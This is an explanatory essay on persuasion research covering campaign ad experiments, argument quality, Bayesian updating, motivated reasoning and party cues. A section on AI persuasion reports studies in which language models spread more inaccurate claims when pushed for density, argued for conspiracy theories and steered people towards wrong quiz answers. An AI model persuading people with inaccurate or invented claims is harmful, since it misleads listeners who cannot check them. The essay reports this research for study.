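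Some of the forecasters' apparent errors may come from noise in the experiment, which collected fewer than 400 answers per message. Even a perfect forecaster would have seemed to make mistakes. But if professionals were much better at forecasting, the difference should still have been visible.

In a smaller study, *Politicizing mask-wearing*, 1,034 academics, practitioners and laypeople predicted the effects of seven messages encouraging Americans to wear masks. The academics and practitioners were somewhat more accurate than the laypeople, although every group overestimated the effects. Expertise may therefore help people predict the effects of some kinds of message.

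An advocate's certainty that her favourite argument will persuade people is weak evidence that it will, though she may still be right that its reasons support its claim. Rules of thumb are also little help in choosing between messages. Hewitt and colleagues examined features such as negative tone, testimonials and new facts, and found that those that predicted a message's success in one election usually did not in another.

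The alternative is testing, which can be affordable. Hewitt and colleagues put the cost of a survey respondent at $2.50. At that price, reliably detecting a 1-point difference between two arguments would take 9,800 people per group and cost about $49,000. An advocate who only has to choose between them needs less certainty. With 1,000 people per group, at a cost of $5,000, the argument that is 1 point better would score higher about 81 percent of the time. The winner will probably do less well later, because its score is likely to include some luck.

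For campaigns that advertise widely, testing can pay for itself. Hewitt and colleagues simulated Senate campaigns with media budgets of $500,000 to $5 million and concluded that these campaigns should spend roughly 10 to 13 percent of the money on experiments. Working America, the canvassing organisation in Kalla and Broockman's studies, used early field experiments to find out which voters it could persuade. Kalla and Broockman reported that in one state it gained 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations this way than by choosing voters through polling and intuition.

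### How measurement can mislead

Survey experiments show a message to people who have agreed to pay attention. In the 2016 advertising experiments, 92 to 95 percent of those who had watched a campaign advertisement remembered doing so. *Exploring the direct and indirect effects of elite influence on public opinion* notes that outside a survey, many people pay little attention to politicians' messages. Partly for this reason, Hewitt and colleagues expect advertisements to have much smaller effects in real campaigns than in their archive. But survey experiments can also underestimate the effect of a message that spreads in conversation, because they miss people who hear it from a friend.

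Field researchers have to account for people they never reach. In a 1998 experiment in New Haven, doorstep visits raised turnout from 44.8 to 47.2 percent, although canvassers reached only 27 percent of the households they were meant to visit. Dividing the 2.4-point gain by 0.27 gives an effect of about 9 points on those they did reach. Comparing people who answered the door with everyone else could mislead, since people who are at home may also be more likely to vote. Kalla and Broockman avoided this problem in their experiments by using a placebo conversation. Canvassers visited both groups and identified the voter with the same opening words, then turned to either the campaign's message or something else. The researchers could then compare people who had answered the door in each group.

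Respondents may also guess what result a researcher wants. Someone who gives an opinion, reads an argument against it and then answers the same question again can easily see the purpose, and may change her answer out of politeness. To reduce this risk, Kalla and Broockman's partner first invited voters by mail to an online survey with dozens of questions on varied subjects. The canvassers came separately, and the follow-up survey was not presented as a test of their visit.

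Dropouts can distort the comparison if more people leave one group than the other. In Coppock and colleagues' experiments, 42 percent of those who started the survey dropped out, but the researchers found no sign that the advertisements had caused this. The Swayable tests from 2018 are less reliable. People in the placebo group skipped more questions and answered "no opinion" more often, perhaps because they had never heard of the candidates. The archive's highest yearly average, 2.3 points, comes from 2018, so that figure deserves more caution than those for other years.

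Effects measured immediately can disappear before they matter. One of the field experiments that Kalla and Broockman reviewed tested television advertisements long before an election. The advertisements gained the candidate 5.4 points at first, but a later measurement found a loss of 0.2 points. In another study, early campaign letters produced a gain of 3.0 points at first and a loss of 0.7 points later. The later estimates are imprecise, but neither suggests that much of the initial gain survived. Some conversations with AI chatbots have had longer-lasting effects, so a follow-up is worth running even when the results for advertisements suggest that no effect will remain.

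Most experiments also present only one side. *Communicating the effectiveness and ineffectiveness of government policies*, a review of many experiments, found that evidence that a policy fails lowers support about as much as evidence that it works raises it. The reviewers could not estimate the effect of seeing both, as people would in a real dispute. Opposing messages do not necessarily cancel a message's effect, though. People in the most contested states saw far more advertising in 2016, yet Coppock and colleagues found that one more advertisement affected them about as much as it affected people elsewhere.

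People who change their stated opinion may not act on it. *Persuasion and Messaging Effects on Climate and Political Attitudes*, a set of research notes, summarises a 2026 experiment on the ten most-cited ways of arguing about climate change. Six shifted several attitudes by 1 to 4 percentage points, but none increased donations to environmental causes. Votes are harder to study than donations because American records show who voted but not for whom. Researchers therefore sometimes assign whole precincts to receive a campaign's message and compare the official counts. In the experiments of this kind that Kalla and Broockman reviewed, the average effect was −0.02 percentage points.

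## Whether stronger arguments persuade more

A randomised experiment can show that one argument changed people's views more than another. To learn whether better arguments persuade more, researchers also need a way to decide beforehand which argument is better, which the most influential experiments on the question lacked.

### Two routes to persuasion

Those experiments tested the elaboration likelihood model, which the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo developed in the 1970s and 1980s. They called careful thought about a message's arguments the central route to persuasion, and reliance on shortcuts the peripheral route. People take the central route only if they are both motivated and able to think hard. A tenant whose rent is at stake may work through the case for rent control, while a homeowner in another city may simply notice that a professor supports it. The model predicts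 that attitudes formed by the central route last longer, resist counterarguments better and are a better guide to behaviour.

In a 1981 experiment summarised in Simply Psychology's *Elaboration Likelihood Model*, 145 undergraduates heard a speech in favour of compulsory final exams. The experimenters told some students that the exams would begin the next year and others that they would begin in ten years. They also varied the strength of the arguments and whether the speech was attributed to a Princeton professor or a local high-school student. Students who expected to face the exams responded to the arguments regardless of the speaker's status, while the others responded mainly to status. In another experiment, published in 1984, adding weak arguments to a message did not make it more persuasive to people with a stake in the issue. People without a stake were more persuaded the more arguments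 they read, almost regardless of quality.

Later evidence partly supports this. According to Simply Psychology, Carpenter (2015) pooled 134 effects and found that strong arguments had a larger advantage over weak ones among people who were thinking hard. The pattern was weaker in studies that measured attitudes before and after the message. FORRT's *Effects of need for cognition on message evaluation, recall, and persuasion* records a replication with 2,365 participants as a mixed result. Participants considered the stronger arguments more compelling, but argument strength accounted for only about 3 percent of the variation in their judgements. The original study had found that argument strength mattered more to people who enjoy thinking, but the replication found no reliable sign of this.

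### How the experimenters chose the strong arguments

Petty and Cacioppo chose their strong arguments by pretest. As O'Keefe complained, this defines an argument's strength by its effects. The model's main prediction can therefore hardly fail. If strong arguments did no better than weak ones among careful readers, the experimenters could conclude that they had picked the wrong arguments or that the readers had not been careful. O'Keefe compared the finding that strong arguments persuade careful readers to the discovery that bachelors are unmarried, in a passage quoted in *A Normative And Empirical Approach* (2002).

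Areni and Lutz (1988), in *The role of argument quality in the elaboration likelihood model*, examined how the two sets of arguments differed apart from their success. They separated argument strength, which is how likely a proposal is to have the promised consequence, from argument valence, which is how desirable that consequence is. When they asked people to rate Petty and Cacioppo's arguments for the exam, the strong and weak ones differed only in valence. The strong arguments cited benefits such as higher starting salaries, whereas one of the weak arguments was that the exam would make students more anxious.

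*A Normative And Empirical Approach* checked the reasoning directly by having two judges ask critical questions about each of the 18 arguments, such as whether something else could explain the evidence. One strong argument was that grades had risen by 31 percent after Duke University introduced the exam, compared with 8 percent at similar universities without it. The answers were unfavourable 3 percent of the time for the strong arguments and 25 percent for the weak ones. So the strong arguments were better reasoned as well as more attractive, although the people in Areni and Lutz's study had not noticed the difference in reasoning.

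The same paper describes an experiment in which two versions of a text promised the same benefits, but one gave weaker reasons. Sixty Dutch students read that an oral exam would raise grades, improve teaching and lead to higher starting salaries. The weak version cited a university where grades had risen, but that university had also replaced all its lectures with tutorials, which might explain the rise. A teacher vouched for the better teaching, and the evidence on salaries came from a single hotel and catering school. This version persuaded students about as well as the strong one, even when they expected to take the exam themselves. Only 2 of the 302 thoughts the students wrote down mentioned the flaws.

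With only 15 people in each condition, the experiment could reliably detect a difference among the students who expected to take the exam only if it was very large, about one standard deviation. It therefore can't show that good reasoning makes no difference. The lists of thoughts are more informative, because they suggest that many readers overlook a rival explanation even when it is on the page.

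Larger experiments have found that arguments of higher normative quality persuade more. In one, 237 Americans and 231 Britons judged claims on which few people have firm opinions, such as that computer games improve people's sense of direction. The strong statistical evidence described an effect in 78 percent of 314 people, and the weak evidence an effect in 35 percent of 46 people. The strong expert evidence came from a professor of game research, and the weak from a professor of linguistics. Compared with no evidence, strong evidence raised acceptance of a claim by 0.32 points on a five-point scale and weak evidence raised it by 0.15. The advantage of strong evidence was clear among the Britons but too small among the Americans to distinguish from chance. Across 26 such comparisons, with 5,052 people in several countries, the correlation between argument quality and acceptance was about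 0.2, which means quality accounts for roughly 4 percent of the variation in acceptance.

Stating the conclusion explicitly also seems to help slightly. *Persuasive Success and Normatively Desirable Argumentative Conduct* (2002) describes a review of 17 studies, which found that messages that stated their overall conclusion were more persuasive than messages that left it unstated, with a correlation of about 0.1. An advocate therefore gains something by arguing well and openly, but on a question where the audience has no settled view, an opponent with poor evidence can still expect to shift opinion perhaps half as much.

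### How far a good argument should move someone

Even a listener who reasons perfectly will be moved further by an argument in some circumstances than in others. Probability theory offers a standard for how far he should move. If odds are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false, then Bayes' rule says

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false. A ratio of 1 means the evidence has no bearing on the claim.

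An argument can be equally strong for two people and still move them by different amounts, because they start with different beliefs. Suppose an advocate tells a sceptic and a believer that outside testers found a serious flaw in an AI system after the company's own testers had missed it. Both listeners consider such a report three times as likely if outside testing generally makes AI systems safer than if it does not. The sceptic initially gives a 20 percent probability that it does, or odds of 0.25. Multiplying by 3 gives odds of 0.75, or a probability of about 43 percent. The believer starts at 80 percent, or odds of 4, and ends with odds of 12, or about 92 percent. The sceptic has moved 23 points and the believer 12.

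If the listeners distrust the advocate, the ratio falls. Say they think an honest advocate would have such a story to tell with probability 0.6 if the claim were true and 0.2 if it were false, while a dishonest one would produce a story either way. If they put the chance that this advocate is honest at 36 percent, the ratio is

(0.36 × 0.6 + 0.64 × 1) ÷ (0.36 × 0.2 + 0.64 × 1) ≈ 1.2.

| Belief before the argument | After, with a ratio of 3 | After, with a ratio of 1.2 |
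|---|---|---|
| 20 percent | 43 percent | 23 percent |
| 80 percent | 92 percent | 83 percent |

The distrustful sceptic moves only 3 points, which is exactly how she should respond given her doubts about the advocate. He might wrongly conclude from this that she is closed to reason. Wording the same story better would not help much. He would do better to let her check it with someone she trusts.

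If six pieces of evidence are independent and each has a likelihood ratio of 1.2, together they are worth about as much as one piece with a ratio of 3, since 1.2⁶ ≈ 3. Six stories from the same distrusted advocate are not independent, because whatever makes a listener doubt one also makes them doubt the rest.

A poor argument can lower a listener's belief in the claim it supports. If she expects the advocate to begin with his best evidence and he begins with a single hotel school, she may reasonably infer that he has nothing better. This would help explain why weak arguments sometimes weaken the advocate's case with an attentive audience.

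### Real political arguments

Most political arguments concern questions on which people already have opinions. *For Everyday Arguments Prior Beliefs Play a Larger Role on Perceived Quality* reports three experiments on how these opinions and an argument's quality affect people's ratings of it. Participants rated good arguments above bad ones, but the maximum effect of prior belief on their ratings was larger than that of quality.

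Some of this is consistent with Bayes' rule. Someone with good reason to think a conclusion is false also has reason to suspect an error in an argument for it, even if she can't find the error. The ratings alone don't show whether participants were reasoning this way or rejecting conclusions because they disliked them.

In *The Variable Persuasiveness of Political Rhetoric*, Blumenau and Lauderdale (2021) tested whether any type of argument works across policy issues. They wrote 336 arguments, covering 14 types for and against each of 12 policies, including a third runway at Heathrow and a tax on sugar. Most were modelled on speeches in the British Parliament. Survey respondents saw the arguments in pairs and chose the more persuasive. Appeals to expert authority were among the strongest types on average, while personal attacks and metaphors were the weakest.

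These averages did not predict well how persuasive an individual argument would be, because arguments of the same type differed from each other much more than the types did. Some appeals to authority were among the weakest arguments in the experiment, and comparisons with other countries were among both the most and the least persuasive, depending on the issue. Respondents' choices were still a useful measure of persuasiveness, since the arguments they chose more often also tended to change attitudes more in a separate experiment with different people.

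The success of appeals to authority seems to conflict with Deans-Browne and colleagues' finding that people rate such appeals below incoherent arguments. This is probably because the two studies used different kinds of authority. Blumenau and Lauderdale's authorities had expertise in the subject, while Deans-Browne and colleagues used endorsements from well-known figures. An endorsement should count as support for a claim only if the endorser is in a position to know, and respondents' judgements appear to follow that rule.

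Observational studies give more mixed results. Weber (2024), in *Measures of Argument Strength*, analysed 7,961 real debates and found that audiences tended to favour the side that cited more sources, but also the side that was less specific about quantities and used more abstract language. By most normative standards, citing sources makes an argument better but being vague about numbers doesn't. Debaters who differ in these habits probably differ in other ways too, so the results don't show that leaving out figures would make an advocate more persuasive.

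*Using Arguments to Persuade* (Hüning, Mechtenberg and Wang, 2022) measured success by how people said they had voted, which is closer to what advocates want. In the week before California's 2018 vote on rent control, 1,126 people joined online chats, mostly in groups of five, and an algorithm identified which messages contained an argument. People who had planned to support rent control were more likely to vote against it when their group had produced more arguments against it. The study found no comparable effect among opponents of rent control, perhaps because supporters offered few arguments. Yet on average people who had chatted voted much like people who had not, since supporters were in the majority and also reinforced each other. The researchers assigned people to groups at random but did not control how many arguments anyone made, so groups with many arguments may also have contained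 better-informed or more confident speakers.

The structure of a discussion seems to reveal little about whether it will change someone's mind. *Have You Been Convinced?* (Bhargava, Tonelli and Martín-Rodilla, 2026) describes a system that splits discussions on r/ChangeMyView into propositions and uses a language model to identify which ones support or attack others. It then calculates how far the attacks should weaken the original poster's main claim. The researchers tested it on 384 discussions, 202 of which had changed the poster's view. Given one discussion that changed the poster's view and one that did not, the system would identify which was which about 56 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. A much simpler formula, based on features such as the number of attacks, reached 59 percent. The system did no better than guessing when it weighted each proposition by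 its relevance to the main claim.

The prediction may be weak partly because the system made errors in mapping the arguments. But it would also be weak if persuasion depended heavily on things that a map of the argument leaves out, such as what the poster already knew and whether the facts in the replies were new to them.

### What makes AI models persuasive

Experiments with human speakers can rarely test thousands of variations in how the speaker argues. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues used language models as the speakers instead in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (*Science*, December 2025). In their three experiments, 76,977 British adults took part, and 19 models argued for assigned positions on 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation that lasted nine minutes on average. The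 researchers compared their final opinions with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

Each model followed one of eight prompts chosen at random. The basic prompt was simply to be as persuasive as possible. Others called for storytelling, appeals to the listener's moral values, or deep canvassing, in which the speaker draws out the listener's own experiences. The most successful prompt, which was to concentrate on facts and evidence, moved opinion by 10.60 points, 27 percent more than the 8.34 points for the basic prompt. Appeals to moral values and deep canvassing did worse than the basic prompt.

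Some widely feared techniques made less difference. Giving the model information about the listener added 0.43 points on average. Training a model with ten times as much computing power added about 1.6 points. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o that were thought to be equal in size differed by 3.5 points, apparently because OpenAI had changed how it trained the model after its initial learning from text. All the models dated from May 2025 or earlier, so these effects may be larger or smaller in current ones.

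When the researchers contacted participants a month later, 36 to 42 percent of GPT-4o's original effect remained. The effect was much more durable than those of the early campaign advertisements and letters in the field experiments.

The researchers also counted the fact-checkable claims in about 91,000 conversations, a measure they call information density. The newer GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation when told to use facts and evidence, and fewer than 10 under the other prompts. Across the prompts, each additional claim was associated with about 0.30 points more persuasion.

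Accuracy moved in the opposite direction. An AI fact-checker, whose ratings agreed closely with those of professionals, judged 81 percent of all claims accurate. For the newer GPT-4o, it judged 78 percent accurate under the other prompts but only 62 percent under the information prompt. The pattern also appeared when the researchers changed the model instead of the prompt.

| Change | Effect on persuasion (percentage points) | Effect on share of claims rated accurate (percentage points) |
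|---|---|---|
| Newer GPT-4o instead of older | +3.50 | −12.53 |
| Selecting the replies that a second model predicts will persuade most | +2.32 | −2.22 |
| Training on examples of persuasive conversations | +0.26 (not distinguishable from zero) | +4.89 |
| Telling a model to fabricate information | −0.73 (not distinguishable from zero) | −2.51 |

The figures in the middle two rows come from open-source Llama models. The last row compares a Llama model prompted to use fabricated information with the same model given the ordinary information prompt.

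Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, prompt and training would shift opinion by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average condition. Its conversations contained 22.1 claims, 29.7 percent of them inaccurate, while the average conversation contained 5.6 claims, 16 percent of them inaccurate. A listener would therefore hear roughly three times as many accurate claims as usual, but about seven times as many inaccurate ones.

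### Whether more information causes more persuasion

The experiments support, but do not establish, the idea that people change their minds because they receive more facts. The researchers randomly assigned models and prompts, but not the number of claims. A prompt that asks for facts and evidence could also make a model sound more confident or expert, stay closer to the subject, or choose better arguments. Any of these could persuade people, and the number of claims would then rise alongside persuasion without causing it.

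There were also only eight prompts to compare. The average correlation between information density and persuasion was 0.76, but the interval around it ran from 0.05 to 0.99, so the true relationship could be anything from negligible to almost perfect. Other comparisons in the study also link information density to persuasion. For example, it accounted for 44 percent of the variation in persuasion across all the experimental conditions. But these conditions, like the prompts, differed in many respects besides the number of claims.

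A direct test would be to remove some claims at random from a conversation while keeping its length and tone the same. If the versions with fewer claims persuaded people less, the claims themselves would be the likely cause.

Even that result would not show how the claims persuaded people. Listeners might weigh each claim as evidence, or they might respond to the number of claims, like the uninvolved participants in the 1984 experiment, who found more arguments more persuasive almost regardless of their quality. Paid participants may have had little personal stake in an issue that a researcher picked for them. And few people can check 25 claims in nine minutes, so a long list could impress them even if a third of it were wrong.

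The experiment is evidence against the cynical explanation that falsehoods persuade better than facts. Telling a model to fabricate did not make it more persuasive, and conversations with more inaccurate claims were no more persuasive once the researchers allowed for the total number of claims. The UK's AI Security Institute, which took part in the research, suggests in *How do AI models persuade?* that a model pressed for more and more facts may run out of reliable ones and start adding weaker material. The inaccuracy would then be a by-product of the number of claims. This should not reassure listeners much, because inaccurate claims did not make the model detectably less persuasive either.

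### Whether reasoned debate favours the truth

In *Guided By The Beauty Of Our Weapons*, a well-known 2017 post on his blog Slate Star Codex, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander argues that logical debate favors people who are right, because they can find stronger evidence and more experts to support them. He calls debate an "asymmetric weapon" and contrasts it with violence and rhetoric, which are symmetric because they work equally well for people who are right and people who are wrong. For example, a health agency can make a moving documentary about a smoker with lung cancer, but a tobacco company can make an equally moving one about a man whose cancer came from asbestos. Someone who relies on symmetric weapons can still win, but only through luck or greater skill.

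Alexander limits the claim to ideal conditions, which he says may never occur. He thinks a debate can be productive only if two people choose to talk, respect each other and accept that they might be wrong. They must also agree on what they are debating and have no audience to impress. He suggests keeping a phone at hand to settle simple questions of fact. He expects even such debates to work slowly and produce partial victories.

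The experiments with strong and weak evidence modestly support Alexander's claim, since stronger evidence was about twice as persuasive to people with no firm opinion. But people can have good evidence for a false claim. The study by Hackenburg and colleagues can't settle the matter either, because most of its issues were policy questions with no agreed right answer. Its fabrication test compared true and false reasons for the same position, whereas Alexander's claim is about true and false conclusions.

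Testing whether stronger arguments persuade more requires equally skilled speakers to argue for conclusions known to be true or false. Schoenegger and colleagues did this in 2025, in *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders*, with a quiz in which paid human persuaders or a language model tried to steer people towards correct or incorrect answers. The model was more persuasive than the humans in both cases, raising quiz takers' accuracy when it argued for correct answers and lowering their accuracy when it argued for incorrect ones.

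In a 2026 paper, *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, Costello and colleagues had 2,724 Americans talk with GPT-4o about a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. The model argued either for or against the theory. A version without the usual safeguards raised belief when arguing for a theory about as much as it lowered belief when arguing against one, and the ordinary version produced similar results. But when the researchers told the model to use only accurate information, it became much worse at promoting the theories.

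These results suggest that the advantage of truth depends on a rule against making things up. A debate can have evidence on both sides and polite answers to questions, and still favour neither side if one speaker can invent evidence that the listener can't check. Alexander's conditions partly address this, since someone who wants to find out whether they are wrong has no reason to invent facts. A chatbot told to defend one side does not meet those conditions, so the experiments are better evidence of what happens without them than evidence against his view.

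Even when both speakers are strictly accurate, the advantage may take time to appear. Suppose 100 established facts bear on a question, with 60 favouring the correct answer and 40 favouring the wrong one. If each side has time to present ten, both can fill their time with true statements, and the listener can't tell which side has more left. If both have to continue without repeating or inventing anything, the side that is wrong will run out after 40. Real facts differ in importance, but a short debate can easily end before the better-supported side benefits from its extra evidence.

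Alexander later argued in Slate Star Codex's *Asymmetric Weapons Gone Bad* that on some questions the easy arguments support the wrong answer, so more debate can initially lead people further from the truth. His example is congressional pay. He thinks the United States should pay members of Congress much more, because the cost per taxpayer would be tiny and slightly better decisions on enormous budgets would repay it many times over. An opponent need only ask why millionaires should get a raise while single mothers live on the minimum wage. Even if he is wrong about congressional pay, anyone whose case takes several steps to explain needs listeners who will hear all of them, and a television interview or a short post may favor whoever has the simpler argument.

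## Prior beliefs, party loyalty and trust in the speaker

People usually already have an opinion when they hear a political argument. Many also support a party that has taken a side, and they start judging the speaker before they have heard her reasons. For decades, many psychologists and political scientists expected these people to resist good evidence and even to become more convinced of their original view.

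Their explanation was motivated reasoning. Coppock's *Persuasion in Parallel* (2021) describes this as the theory that people want to be right but also want to reach particular conclusions, and that they distort new information when the second desire is stronger. A gun owner might check every footnote of a study that favours gun control but only skim a study that opposes it.

### The case that people resist

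In 1979 the psychologists Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper recruited 48 students, half of whom supported the death penalty and half of whom opposed it. Each student read about two invented studies of whether executions deter murder. One compared murder rates before and after states introduced the death penalty, and the other compared neighbouring states with and without it. The researchers varied which of the two supported deterrence. Students thought the study that agreed with them was more convincing and better conducted, whichever method it used. After reading both, supporters said they had become more supportive and opponents more opposed.

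Charles Taber and Milton Lodge brought the theory into political science in 2006. They asked students to read arguments about gun control and affirmative action and to be even-handed. The students still rated arguments for their own side as stronger and thought of more objections to opposing arguments. When they could choose what to read, they mostly chose sources they expected to agree with. Students with firm views and more political knowledge showed this "motivated scepticism" most clearly, and their attitudes became more extreme.

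Dan Kahan and colleagues tested whether people who are good with numbers are less biased by their politics when they interpret data. They showed some Americans the results of a trial of a skin cream. Among people who used the cream, the rash improved for 223 and worsened for 75. Among people who did not, it improved for 107 and worsened for 21. The cream looks successful from the raw counts, but the rash improved for only 75 percent of those who used it, compared with 84 percent of those who did not. Numerate participants got this right more often. Other participants saw the same figures presented as crime data from cities that had or had not banned concealed handguns. Here numerate people did well mainly when the correct answer suited their politics, so liberals and conservatives disagreed more if they were good with numbers. Kahan attributed this to people using their abilities to defend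 beliefs that mark them as members of their group. Michael Stagnaro and colleagues later found no association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large, representative sample of Americans.

In a 2010 study by Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler, participants read a news article suggesting that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction before the American invasion. Some versions included a correction, and conservatives who read it became more convinced that the weapons had existed. A message that moves people away from the view it argues for is said to backfire. The evidence for this effect was thin. According to Graph Paper Diaries' blog post *5 Things You Should Know About the “Backfire Effect”*, the early sample was 130 college students, a quarter of them conservative, which leaves about 16 conservatives for each version.

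### What larger experiments found

Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter tested corrections on 52 issues with more than 10,100 participants and found none that backfired. In an interview with Poynter (2016), they said that people across the political spectrum had moved at least partway towards the facts. They did not rule out motivated reasoning, since people were especially glad to accept corrections that contradicted the other side. Someone can also accept that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction and still think the invasion was right.

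Coppock, who also led the 2016 advertising experiments, found much the same for arguments about policy. He and Andrew Guess repeated the death-penalty study with 682 people. The original researchers had shown every student both studies and relied on the students' own accounts of how their opinions had changed. Guess and Coppock randomly varied the evidence people saw and also asked directly for their opinions. Supporters and opponents of the death penalty both moved in the direction of the evidence they saw.

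In another experiment, Coppock and two colleagues had people read a newspaper article by Rand Paul, a Republican senator, in favour of a flat tax. Afterwards readers and a control group rated the proposal from 1 to 7. Among people recruited through an online job site, the article raised support by 1.13 points for Republicans and 0.54 for Democrats. Among journalists, lawyers, congressional staff and other policy professionals, the gains were 0.52 and 0.29. Coppock concludes from many such experiments that an argument moves opposed groups in the same direction and by similar amounts, which he calls persuasion in parallel. The movement is usually small, around five percentage points, and within ten days only a third to a half of it remains.

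"Similar amounts" overstates how closely the parties matched in the flat-tax result. Republicans in the online sample moved twice as far as Democrats, a larger difference than chance would usually produce. Both parties still moved in the same direction in both samples. Nyhan himself has since praised Coppock's book, writing in a comment on the publisher's page that persuasive messages "have similar effects for all kinds of people".

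### Disliking, ignoring and moving away

Writers on this subject often treat three claims about unwelcome evidence as one: that people judge it more harshly, that it doesn't change their views, and that it shifts their views away from the conclusion it supports.

An example in an earlier draft of Coppock's book helps separate them. A progressive spends Thanksgiving dinner listening to an uncle who wants a wall on the Mexican border. Without the conversation, she would have rated the wall 2 out of 100, other border security spending 20, and her uncle 90. After it, she rates the wall 1, the other spending 25, and her uncle 8. She is furious and would say he had completely failed to persuade her, but some of his arguments have made her more favorable to other border security spending.

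The evidence that people judge unwelcome arguments more harshly is strong. Lord, Ross and Lepper found this, as did Taber and Lodge, and in the experiments on everyday arguments, prior belief affected ratings more than quality did. The harsh ratings in these studies do not prove motivated reasoning, because someone with good grounds for her view has reason to doubt evidence against it.

On average, people who have read an argument generally move towards its conclusion, though they may not on some subjects. An analysis of many earlier studies found that corrections of scientific misinformation had no reliable effect on average. In *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation* (2025), Chan and Albarracin defend that analysis against critics who think the corrections work.

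The claim that arguments backfire has the least support of the three, so an angry reply is poor evidence that an advocate's argument did harm. But an average can conceal individuals whose views moved away from the argument, as some readers' views may have in the Northwestern experiment.

### Why the two sides stay apart

If 70 percent of one party and 30 percent of another support a law, and an argument raises both figures by five points, the parties are still 40 points apart. In *Conversation Among Critics* (2023), the political scientist Diana Mutz and four others discussed Coppock's book. Mutz asked how such parallel movement could lead to consensus if the two sides never converge.

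Jamie Druckman, another critic, replied that agreement is more plausible on facts than on policies, since people who accept the same facts may still have different values. But an advocate does not always need the parties to move closer together. If the two parties are the same size, the five-point gain raises overall support from 50 to 55 percent, which could be enough to pass a ballot measure.

Andrew Little added that people may also move apart in their views because they hear different arguments. Suppose each argument moves every listener one point toward its side. A Democrat who hears eight arguments for a law and two against it moves six points in favour, while a Republican who hears the reverse moves six points against. The gap between them grows by 12 points, although both respond to each argument in the same way.

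John Sides questioned how much the experiments reveal about politics outside them. He shared a chart of American opinion showing that the parties had moved together on gay rights and legal marijuana but apart on many other issues. Most political messages include cues about each side's position, which Coppock deliberately excludes from his theory. Sides also asked whether persuasion still counts as parallel if one party moves two or three times as far as the other. The flat-tax experiment comes close to his example.

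The critics also disagreed about how much of the theory of motivated reasoning still held. Little thought the theory had never clearly implied that unwelcome information would backfire, and that motivated reasoning would more often weaken its effect than reverse it. Druckman noted that Coppock had neither measured people's motives nor studied how they search for information. An argument can therefore shift the views of everyone who reads it and still have little effect on a divided public, because the people who most need to hear it avoid it.

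### Party cues against arguments

A party cue is a signal of where a party or its leaders stand on an issue. In *Party Over Policy* (2003), Cohen compared the effects of party cues and policy content on people's views. He gave students a news report about an invented welfare programme. A generous version paid a family with one child almost $800 a month and added housing, day care and college tuition. A harsh version paid $250 a month for at most 18 months, with none of these extras. In one experiment, liberal students rated one version from 1 to 7. Some read a report that didn't mention the parties, while others read that nearly all of one party's members in the House of Representatives supported the programme.

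| What liberal students read | Generous programme | Harsh programme |
|---|---|---|
| No mention of parties | 4.75 | 3.31 |
| Which party supported it | 3.20 (Republicans) | 5.00 (Democrats) |

The party label reversed the liberal students' preference. Conservative students also followed their party, favouring a lavish programme that Republicans supported over a meagre one that Democrats supported. The students had read the report carefully enough to remember its details, and when Cohen asked what had shaped their opinion, they said those details and their own philosophy had mattered far more than the parties.

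Cohen's experiments were small, with 28 to 79 students each, and the students had no established view of the programme because he had made it up. The main reports also quoted politicians arguing about the policy, so students could have been responding to those remarks. When he removed the quotations for 29 liberals, learning that Democrats opposed the generous programme still lowered its rating by 1.13 points.

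Michael Barber and Jeremy Pope found a similar effect with a real leader. In early 2017 they asked Americans about policies on which Donald Trump had taken both liberal and conservative positions at various times, so they could truthfully attribute either to him. Republicans moved towards whichever position they were told he held. Strong Republicans, people who approved of Trump and people who called themselves conservative were among the most likely to follow him, even to a liberal policy. *Does issue importance attenuate partisan cue-taking* describes related research in which people changed their positions after learning how each party had voted in Congress. In *Partisan Influence on Policy Preferences in Retrenching the Welfare State*, Nemčok, Wass and Vesa found a similar pattern outside experiments. When Finnish governments cut welfare, voters' preferences shifted towards the reforms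 that their own parties had started.

None of these experiments shows whether a party cue stops people from listening to an argument. Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023) tested this in *Partisans’ receptivity to persuasive messaging is undiminished by countervailing party leader cues* by setting arguments against the positions of Trump and Joe Biden. More than 5,000 people who had voted for one of them gave opinions on several issues from a set of 24. Before each question they saw their leader's position, an argument against that position, both, or neither. For example, some Trump voters read that he supported waterboarding terrorism suspects, together with a passage citing a Senate report's finding that such methods rarely produced reliable intelligence.

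The leader's position often moved people more than the argument did. But the argument had about the same effect whether or not people knew that their leader disagreed. Brailey and Kelly (2024) reanalysed the data and confirmed the result in *A Robustness Reproduction of Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023)*.

In a hypothetical example, support for a policy is 50 percent among people who see nothing, 55 percent among those who see only the argument and 40 percent among those who see only the leader's opposition. If the two effects add up, support will be 45 percent among people who see both. The argument still raises support by five points, from 40 to 45 percent, but an advocate who sees support fall from 50 to 45 percent might think it persuaded nobody.

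The arguments may be less persuasive in real disputes. Participants in the study saw leaders' positions without the justifications and talking points that partisan media usually supply, according to the study's press release, *Research finds Americans are more receptive to counter-partisan messages than previously thought* (2023).

Information about a policy can also make people rely less on party cues. In an experiment described on an LSE blog (2019), Democrats supported whichever tax their party backed, sales or income, until they learned that sales taxes fall more heavily on the poor. Tappin and Mckay (2026), in *Estimating the causal effects of cognitive effort and policy information*, ran two large experiments and found that policy information reduced the influence of party cues, whereas getting people to think harder did not. Cohen's students had plenty of information and followed their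 party anyway, so the effect probably depends on the issue and on whether people can use the information. Some voters may also search the details for further hints of what their group would think (NOMIS Foundation, *Policy over party*, 2026).

This gives advocates a reason to explain a policy before the parties divide over it, as they have begun to do over AI. After that, the same argument may be just as persuasive but still have less effect than party cues.

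### Who is speaking

Endorsements are riskier than arguments. *Endorsements vs. information* (2025), by Baxter-King, Coppock and colleagues, reports ten experiments with 85,191 Americans during the COVID-19 pandemic. Some participants read that a particular person had endorsed a vaccine, while others read official guidance or facts about the disease.

| Message | Average effect (percentage points) | Differences between parties |
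|---|---|---|
| Trump endorses a future vaccine (October 2020) | −9.2 | Lowered Democrats' willingness, raised that of strong Republicans |
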